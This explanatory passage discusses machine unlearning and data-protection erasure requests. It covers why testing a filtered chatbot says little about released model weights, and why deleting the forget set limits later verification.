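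The purpose of the request therefore matters. If a chatbot falsely says that someone has a criminal conviction, that person mainly needs it to stop, and testing the chatbot with many different prompts is a reasonable way to check that it has. But if a hospital has trained a model on someone's medical records and released the weights, testing the hospital's own chatbot would reveal very little about what other people could extract. The hospital would need to test the weights directly, or retrain the model and ask everyone to replace the old version, though it couldn't force them to.

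Hutson and colleagues argue that even a model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one may not fulfil the purpose of privacy law, because it may still contain patterns that let someone identify the person. This may be so even if the patterns come from other people's data, since information about a person is still their personal data when somebody else published it. A request to erase everything about them can therefore cover far more than the records they supplied. Kolpakov notes in *The AI right to unlearn* that there is still no consensus on what counts as successful erasure.

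Under current European guidance, documented tests can support a company's answer to an erasure request, but they aren't conclusive. They are most convincing when they test for the harm in question, cover the most exposed people, and include direct access to the model wherever outsiders have it. Trying a few prompts on a filtered chatbot is the least convincing way to show that the underlying model is anonymous.

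Many unlearning methods, and most tests of whether they worked, need the forget set. A company that deletes the source data first may therefore be unable to run a better method or a stronger attack later, unless the person sends the data again. It can still retrain on the remaining data, but that is the expense it was trying to avoid.
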